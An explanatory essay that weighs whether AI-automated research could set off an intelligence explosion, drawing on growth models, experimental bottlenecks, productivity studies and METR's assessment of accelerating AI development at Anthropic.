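For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. These give a return of 0.31, close to Trammell and Korinek's 1/3. If the AI workforce grew tenfold a year, as effective compute has recently, the level of technology would eventually double every year.

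According to the same paper, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human effort, and the decade brings more than 300 years' worth of progress. These figures are calculated as if thinking were the only input to research.

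A field outside the loop can reach a singularity only if one in AI causes it. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does the number of AI researchers in the field. B may still stay finite, because the largest workforces exist only for the last moments before that date. B becomes infinite only if the total research done by then is infinite, which requires the field's λ to be at least as large as λ minus β in AI research. That difference is 0.39 in the example from Chan and colleagues, so a field with a λ of 0.75 would reach a singularity, but one with so much duplicated work that its λ was 0.3 would not.

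### The cost of searching for discoveries

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a similar rule from a different model of research, in which an AI system generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and a checker accepts or rejects them. The system keeps the accepted candidates and trains on them before the next round.

Some discoveries are easier to hit on than others. Rank them from easiest to hardest, and suppose that the chance of generating the jth one falls as $j^{-\alpha}$, with α (alpha) above 1. After S correct candidates, the system has probably found the discoveries for which $S j^{-\alpha}$ is at least about 1, which are roughly the first $S^{1/\alpha}$. The rest of its correct output repeats what it already has. If a constant share of candidates is correct, the total compute R needed for D different discoveries therefore grows as

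$$R(D) \propto D^{\alpha}$$

The formula also implies that if the compute spent on generating candidates grows exponentially, discoveries can too, but at only 1/α of the rate. If α = 2 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, discoveries grow each year by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8.

| α | Compute needed for ten times the discoveries | Yearly growth in discoveries |
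|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 times | 3.1-fold |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 2.7-fold |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 2.2-fold |
| 2 | 100 times | 1.8-fold |

Avestimehr and colleagues describe these four values of α, which range from 1.05 for open problems in mathematics to 2 for elementary mathematics, as heuristic placeholders. Nobody has measured α for these fields.

The cost law is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = α, so the growth rate is 1/α. The law holds only while retraining leaves the system's spread of candidates close to a fixed starting point. A system that kept getting better at aiming its guesses could do better than the law predicts, while one that trained too heavily on its early successes could do worse because it might never find the alternatives.

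The law also leaves out the cost of testing candidates, which is most of the total cost in many fields. If a candidate costs $1 to generate and $1,000 to test, making generation free lets the same budget cover only 0.1% more candidates. The law also counts all discoveries equally and doesn't account for new instruments or new ways of seeing a problem.

If the checker makes mistakes, the share of newly accepted results that are wrong also grows as discoveries become rare. Suppose that 90% of candidates are wrong and that the checker accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand. When one candidate in a hundred is a new discovery, about 8% of the newly accepted results are wrong. When only one in ten thousand is, 90% of the newly accepted results are wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Mathematicians can largely avoid it by having a computer check formal proofs, but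 laboratory tests always have some errors.

### Projects that have to wait

Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for things that thinking can't hurry. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up. If a project is half thinking and half waiting, making the thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking makes it twice as fast. When AI automates only some research tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which eases the bottleneck. But extra staff can't shorten some waits, such as the time it takes a mouse to age.

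In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a blog post about biomedical research, Blekhman gives a more pessimistic example. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes to things like growing cells, breeding mice to the right genotype (many months), recruiting patients (often years) and waiting for a grant (12 to 18 months from application to award).

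Much of that list is administrative. Institutions could shorten it without new technology, and Blekhman wants them to. The post describes Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory that goes from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules is AI for designing drugs. Blekhman credits the speed to an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

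Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) fits this prediction to Amdahl's law by supposing that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time. AI could then speed up science at most tenfold. But the paper includes running assays in the work that AI accelerates and treats thinking as the bottleneck, the reverse of Blekhman's view. Neither the paper nor Blekhman measures what share of the work AI could accelerate, and the answer depends almost entirely on that share.

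Amdahl's law also assumes that faster thinking leaves the number of experiments unchanged. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, instead divide research into finding a question, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and multiply the productivities of the four stages. Weakness at any stage lowers the total. But if AI doubles the productivity of idea generation, science becomes twice as productive even though testing is no faster, because fewer tests are wasted. Some of these gains have a limit, because one of the four factors is the probability that a team finds a question in a given period, which can't exceed 1.

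This model can't produce a singularity, because Agrawal and colleagues deliberately restrict it to steady growth. They would consider a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational. They also expect human judgment to stay hard for AI to match over the next decade or so, especially where data are scarce.

### Getting more out of each experiment

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half waiting for experiments, AI that speeds up only the thinking can make it at most twice as fast. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the project can become four times as fast. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes this case for fields where physical experiments set the pace. AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

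Simulation can also reduce the number of experiments needed. DeBardeleben (2026) discusses this in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* from the perspective of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with large experimental facilities. A tested simulation can rule out many candidates before any experiment. But researchers can trust it only in conditions where they have compared it with measurements, so more simulation makes good measurements more valuable. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of prediction in biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that finding its more than 200 million structures by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold mainly predicts final shapes and doesn't fully explain why proteins fold as they do or what they do in the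 body.

In a robotic laboratory, AI systems can propose an experiment, run it, analyse the result and choose the next one without waiting for staff. DeBardeleben thinks such laboratories help most where people can standardise the samples and procedures, and much less in sciences that depend on fieldwork, rare events or a few giant instruments.

Running trials in parallel saves time but requires more equipment. If each test can rule out half of the remaining candidates, ten tests in a row find the right one among 1,024. Testing every candidate individually at the same time takes only one round, but about a hundred times as many tests. Running more trials in parallel also doesn't shorten any single trial, so a clinical trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years.

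*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* answers the objection as a whole by arguing that technological progress is an average over fields, so the slowest field doesn't set the pace. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development lagged. This is a fair answer about the total amount of discovery but a weaker one about what people gain from science, since a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't make up for the lack of a cancer drug.

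The paper also tests a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work and the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of their number. A ten-millionfold increase in research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still more than ten times as fast, but the calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. According to the paper, this model no longer clearly supports the claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade.

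If thinking can't replace experiments beyond some point, a field's long-run growth depends on how fast its experimental capacity grows, as in AI research when compute is scarce. Better-designed experiments and robots that work overnight speed up research only once, unless they keep improving. Sustained growth also needs more laboratories, instruments and patients willing to join trials.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

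The argument so far is based on the assumption that an AI system that becomes a better AI researcher also becomes a better biologist. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so AI research could accelerate without other fields speeding up similarly.

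Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them, and on whether that effect weakens. Suppose the growth exponent for algorithms is 1.2, which leads to a singularity. At first, a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 1%, but this effect shrinks by 0.3% with every further 1% gain. The growth rate of broad capability then falls as algorithms improve, and broad capability rises only about 28-fold in total, even as algorithmic efficiency becomes infinite.

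Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one reason for such a weakening is a shortage of data. More training might make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work that has left few records. They admit that dividing work this cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also include other work that is easy to check, such as coding and much of mathematics, and could eventually spread further.

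Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* considers 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks is among the six. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. These are the judgments of people at Epoch AI, not results from tests of AI systems, and reasoning could still speed up parts of the remaining tasks.

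### Mathematics, where the computer can check

In mathematics, an AI system can state a problem, try to solve it and check the answer entirely on a computer. If other sciences are going to speed up, mathematics should speed up first, and there are signs that it has.

One sign comes from the degree–diameter problem, which asks how large a network can be if each point has a limited number of links and any point is within a few steps of every other. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best known networks for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counts 192 replaced records between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of the 126 entries. The sudden rise coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted methods, but earlier record-keeping was incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim the count proves AI caused the rise.

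OpenAI produced its 722 manuscripts by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. It groups the manuscripts into 372 families of results. It says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

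OpenAI also claims to have proved, with the help of up to 10,000 AI agents, that the standard equations for the flow of an incompressible fluid can break down in finite time. A correct proof would settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics, but DeBardeleben still describes this one as a claimed proof.

Even in mathematics, the slow step has moved from producing results to checking and absorbing them. DeBardeleben expects formal checking, independent review and correction to limit how quickly mathematicians can absorb the new results. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement of a theorem, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended and whether the theorem is worth knowing. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of progress, because results can range from ones that open up a field to ones that interest nobody.

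### Laboratory science

In biomedicine, AI's clearest successes so far are in producing candidate hypotheses and treatments. Blekhman discusses two systems that *Nature* reported on together: Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses and experiments, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Researchers have tested some of Co-Scientist's proposals in the laboratory, but human experts chose which ones to test.

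A drug candidate that looks good in cells needs much more testing before it could become a treatment. FutureHouse makes a larger claim for a later system, Kosmos, which it says does six months of research in a day. That figure comes from early users' estimates, not from a comparison of results.

DeBardeleben also describes weaknesses in how AI generates and chooses ideas. One system built a growing map of scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped taking it further from its starting point, although it kept finding links between existing concepts. In another study, AI methods for ranking hypotheses were far from reliable, even on hypotheses from published work. Poor ranking matters more as ideas become easier to generate, because a laboratory that can run only ten experiments has to reject nearly every idea.

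DeBardeleben argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, in answer to the objection that better AI will also get better at choosing and checking, since both involve reasoning. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that AI systems also can't learn from the failed and inconclusive experiments that researchers often leave out of their papers. Publishing those results would be one of the cheaper ways to give AI more data about the physical world.

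*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. Scientists who take up AI may already have been more productive, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Most of that period also came before systems like Robin. Blekhman adds that AI makes papers easier to write without making knowledge easier to produce.

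More studies also add less when they share the same mistakes. If a fifth of the variance in each study's error is common to all of them, averaging ten studies cuts the variance to 28% of a single study's, and averaging a thousand cuts it only to just over 20%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models AI as a fast instrument whose errors are more alike than people's. In this model, as AI does a larger share of the studies, knowledge first improves because there are more studies, then gets worse because shared errors and bias grow. The best share of AI is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies, and lower still if AI tends to leave out negative results.

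The peak in that model follows from assuming that AI's errors stay correlated. DeBardeleben suggests that using several AI models with different starting assumptions might weaken the correlation, though models trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

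## Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

On fixed compute, fully automated AI research accelerates only if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. Nobody can observe λ or β directly. But if algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the rule for human research gives the ratio:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the continuous growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, the return is ln 3 divided by ln 2, or about 1.6. Researchers disagree about both growth rates.

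### What counts as research effort

Headcount is the simplest measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it grows two- to threefold a year at leading AI companies. But those companies also bought many more chips for experiments. Crediting the staff with gains that came from the chips makes the return look too high. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

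$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

The subscripts stand for human labour (L), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K). The weights are right only if companies divide their budgets well.

Suppose that staff numbers double each year and account for a third of spending, and that the rest buys compute, which grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows 2.8-fold a year. The table shows the return for five estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list:

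| What the efficiency estimate covers | Yearly gain | Return, counting staff only | Return, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Pretraining, a 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 |

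Counting compute lowers every return by about a third, which pushes the frontier estimate below 1. A shortage of compute for experiments can also raise the return required for a software-only loop well above 1.

The formula omits spending on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, from better filtering of web text to costly post-training material. If he is right, part of the measured gain came from this omitted input, and the true return is lower.

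The ratio equals the return only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is too low, because the latest increase in effort hasn't yet had its full effect. So the method becomes less reliable when a feedback loop is gaining strength.

### Earlier estimates

The first estimates came from older kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the statistical methods for such estimates in 2024, and this line of work gave returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on such figures in a 2025 paper for Forethought. Their central estimate for AI software was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

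That range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply. The main weakness of the range is that nobody knows whether research on chess programs or image classifiers is a good guide to research on language models. A later study by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the models stylised.

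Davidson and Tom Houlden used the same range of returns in a 2025 simulation of how fast and how large a software explosion would be. They also varied how much room for improvement remains and how much progress speeds up on the day AI takes over the research, from 2-fold to 32-fold. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

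The initial speed-up accounts for much of that result. If efficiency normally triples each year, an eightfold speed-up that lasts a year multiplies it by 3^8, or about 6,600. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so this gain equals nearly four years of progress, even with a return of exactly 1. Ten years of progress would require a ten-billionfold gain, which is hard to reach in a year unless the loop also accelerates.

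### A threshold of 15% per point

These estimates describe fully automated research. For the partly automated research of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by the other two effects in the loop, which are the gain in research effort from more capable AI and the gain in capability from better algorithms. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort by at least about 15%.

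The 15% also follows from how quickly ideas get harder to find. Gaining a point through better algorithms alone takes about 15% more efficiency. At a return of 1, that gain makes ideas harder to find, so reaching the next point at the same pace takes 15% more research effort. The loop is strong enough if each new point improves the AI researchers enough to supply that extra effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to be strong enough, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

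The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period.

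With a return of 1, a gain of 9% per point gives a loop strength of 0.56. The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Return to research | 3% more effort per ECI point | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.9 |

At the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, 9% per point is already enough. But 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and the loop's strength today depends on the effect of the latest point. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight added about 19%, well above the threshold.

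The feedback loop shows signs of strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Of the three inputs, the effect of capability on research effort has the weakest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it, because studies of AI's usefulness rarely report how much more capable one model was than another. The return to research has the next weakest evidence, since no company publishes how it divides its spending. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that growth in AI inference was unimportant, although OpenAI reported that inference's share of its research compute rose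 a hundredfold within six months. If inference accounted for 5% of research spending and grew at that pace, total research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The return would then fall to 0.7, unless efficiency also grew faster than threefold.

### Surveys, trials and lines of code

The fourfold figure comes from people's ratings of their own productivity, which are unreliable. According to METR (2026), AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower in a trial in early 2025. In a later trial, programmers returning from the first took 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the uncertainty ranges from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the reduction was only 4%. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, since the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the trial.

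METR's (2026) survey of technical workers gives somewhat higher numbers. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They claimed a larger gain in speed, about threefold, because AI also leads people to do more low-value work. The size of these estimates is doubtful, but the same people gave all three estimates of value, so the upward trend is somewhat easier to believe.

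AI companies also measure how much code their engineers produce. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Researchers at METR disagree about what the increase implies. One of them, Kwa (2026), argues that it still means coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

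The assumption about quality matters a great deal. Suppose a 1% increase in useful code raises research output by 0.4%. Writing eight times as much code then raises output 2.3-fold if the added code is as useful as the existing code, but only 1.6-fold if the amount of useful code triples.

Anthropic also estimates the share of research its AI does with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still have to wait for the same experiments.

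### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

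Anthropic initiated the assessment and invited METR to take part. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mainly for data analysis. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Anthropic was about to go public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so it had a financial interest in how people saw its progress.

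METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in different stages of training, headcounts, training compute, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few items as too sensitive.

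The public case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

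Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and mean that part of the measured acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own trend the better guide.

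METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If that is right, software progress sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose that compute supplied a little over half of the earlier growth in effective compute, as in the breakdown by Genewein and colleagues, and kept growing at the same rate. Software progress would then have had to become about three times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

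METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's help came from assisting people rather than working alone. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If we took those answers literally and the internal model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, each point would have raised productivity by more than the 15% threshold. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews in which people described their own work, and that work is only one input to research. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

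METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would hold back progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

Outsiders can't check much of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for others to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

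### How far Anthropic agrees

Anthropic's public statements sound more cautious. In August 2026 it reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

The underlying numbers are much closer together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

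The two organisations were also measuring slightly different things. METR's factor of two includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic was asking only about AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in a doubling, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which agrees with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's figure also describes October, two months later than Anthropic's.

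They still disagree about the implications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

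The pace of progress would have to keep rising without further growth in staff, compute or money to show that the feedback loop sustains itself. A doubled pace isn't enough, because a one-time jump in research effort can also produce a burst of progress that later fades.

### The case that the loop is much too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Different values for one parameter, the effect of capability on research effort, can explain most of a gap that size between estimates.

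Engineers who say they are four times as productive are describing only their own work, but research also depends on experiments, which are limited by the supply of chips. If staff make up a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is 3% per point, and the feedback loop would have to be more than five times stronger. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the loop would have to be about 11 times stronger.

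METR's assessment gives some reason to doubt the lowest of these figures. If λ is 1, a 1.6-fold rise in effort makes software progress 1.6 times as fast and total progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. If the pace has truly doubled, either AI helps research more than the pessimistic calculation implies or something else has sped up progress at Anthropic, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

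The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Companies have kept up their pace by multiplying their spending on staff, chips and experiments. In Jones's equation, β represents this effect, which is well documented across research fields.

Progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more research effort, provided that AI researchers' productivity rises faster. At a return of 1, each ECI point gained through algorithms means the next one takes about 15% more research effort, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive to compensate. Garicano and Imas are right about the increase in effort, but whether the loop is strong enough depends on how much each point raises productivity, which their argument doesn't determine.

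If Anthropic's progress has doubled partly because it spends many times as much on running AI agents, the acceleration depends on continued growth in its budget. Revenue from better AI can fund that growth as part of a wider feedback loop, but this isn't evidence that software progress can accelerate on its own.

### The case that the gap is closing

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The group agrees that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set off an intelligence explosion. But they think newer systems are probably approaching that point, and that AI could automate most AI research within a few years.

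The argument depends on AI doing a growing share of research. While people still do most of the work, better AI improves only part of the research effort. As AI takes over more tasks, each software advance improves a larger part of it. At full automation, if efficiency kept improving at its current pace, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

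They therefore put more weight on the return after full automation, for which Ho and Whitfill's estimates are all above 1, than on the weaker loop of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues could be right that the loop is below its threshold now, and Chan and colleagues could also be right that it will exceed the threshold later. Limited experimental compute and any tasks that remain hard to automate could keep it below.

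Chan and colleagues concede that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to leading training runs, a case that corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, near zero. They also have no data on which research tasks will resist automation. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

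Tadepalli's result, in which 49% of the combinations of inputs led to an explosion, lies between the two camps because its central return is close to 1. Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on that return:

| Position | Parameter that matters most | Evidence that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion is possible after full automation (Chan and colleagues) | Return to research above 1 | Efficiency growth set against spending on every input |
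| The loop is not yet self-sustaining (Cunningham and colleagues) | Research effort gained per ECI point | Trials that give research teams models of different ability |
| The loop is far too weak (Naam) | The product of all three numbers | Whether total research output rises as much as individual productivity |
| Progress keeps getting more expensive (Garicano and Imas) | β, compared with gains in AI productivity | Cost per ECI point, corrected for cheaper chips |

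### Do public indices show an acceleration?

Public data show that AI progress sped up, but the change came too early to be good evidence for this loop. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures of capability at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. AI wrote little of the code at AI companies then, so its help with research is very unlikely to have caused the change.

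Growth in inputs may explain part of the recent speed-up. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Companies could expand the compute for this stage very quickly because they had spent so little on it before. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total.

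The case for a second acceleration is weaker in public data. Even thezvi, who believes one is under way, accepts that released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is well below its figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI says its measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check.

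Revenue growth can be misleading in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company's growth was speeding up.

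Forecasters did not expect a large acceleration soon. In a METR study from August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median person with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. A doubling at one company a year after the study is well short of that, though METR considers it a substantial part of the way there.

We don't yet know whether progress has outpaced its inputs. Training compute doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's recent gains, but training is only one of the company's expenses. A proper test would compare growth in capability with combined growth in staff, experiments and AI inference. METR saw records of all three, but the public version of its report omits them.
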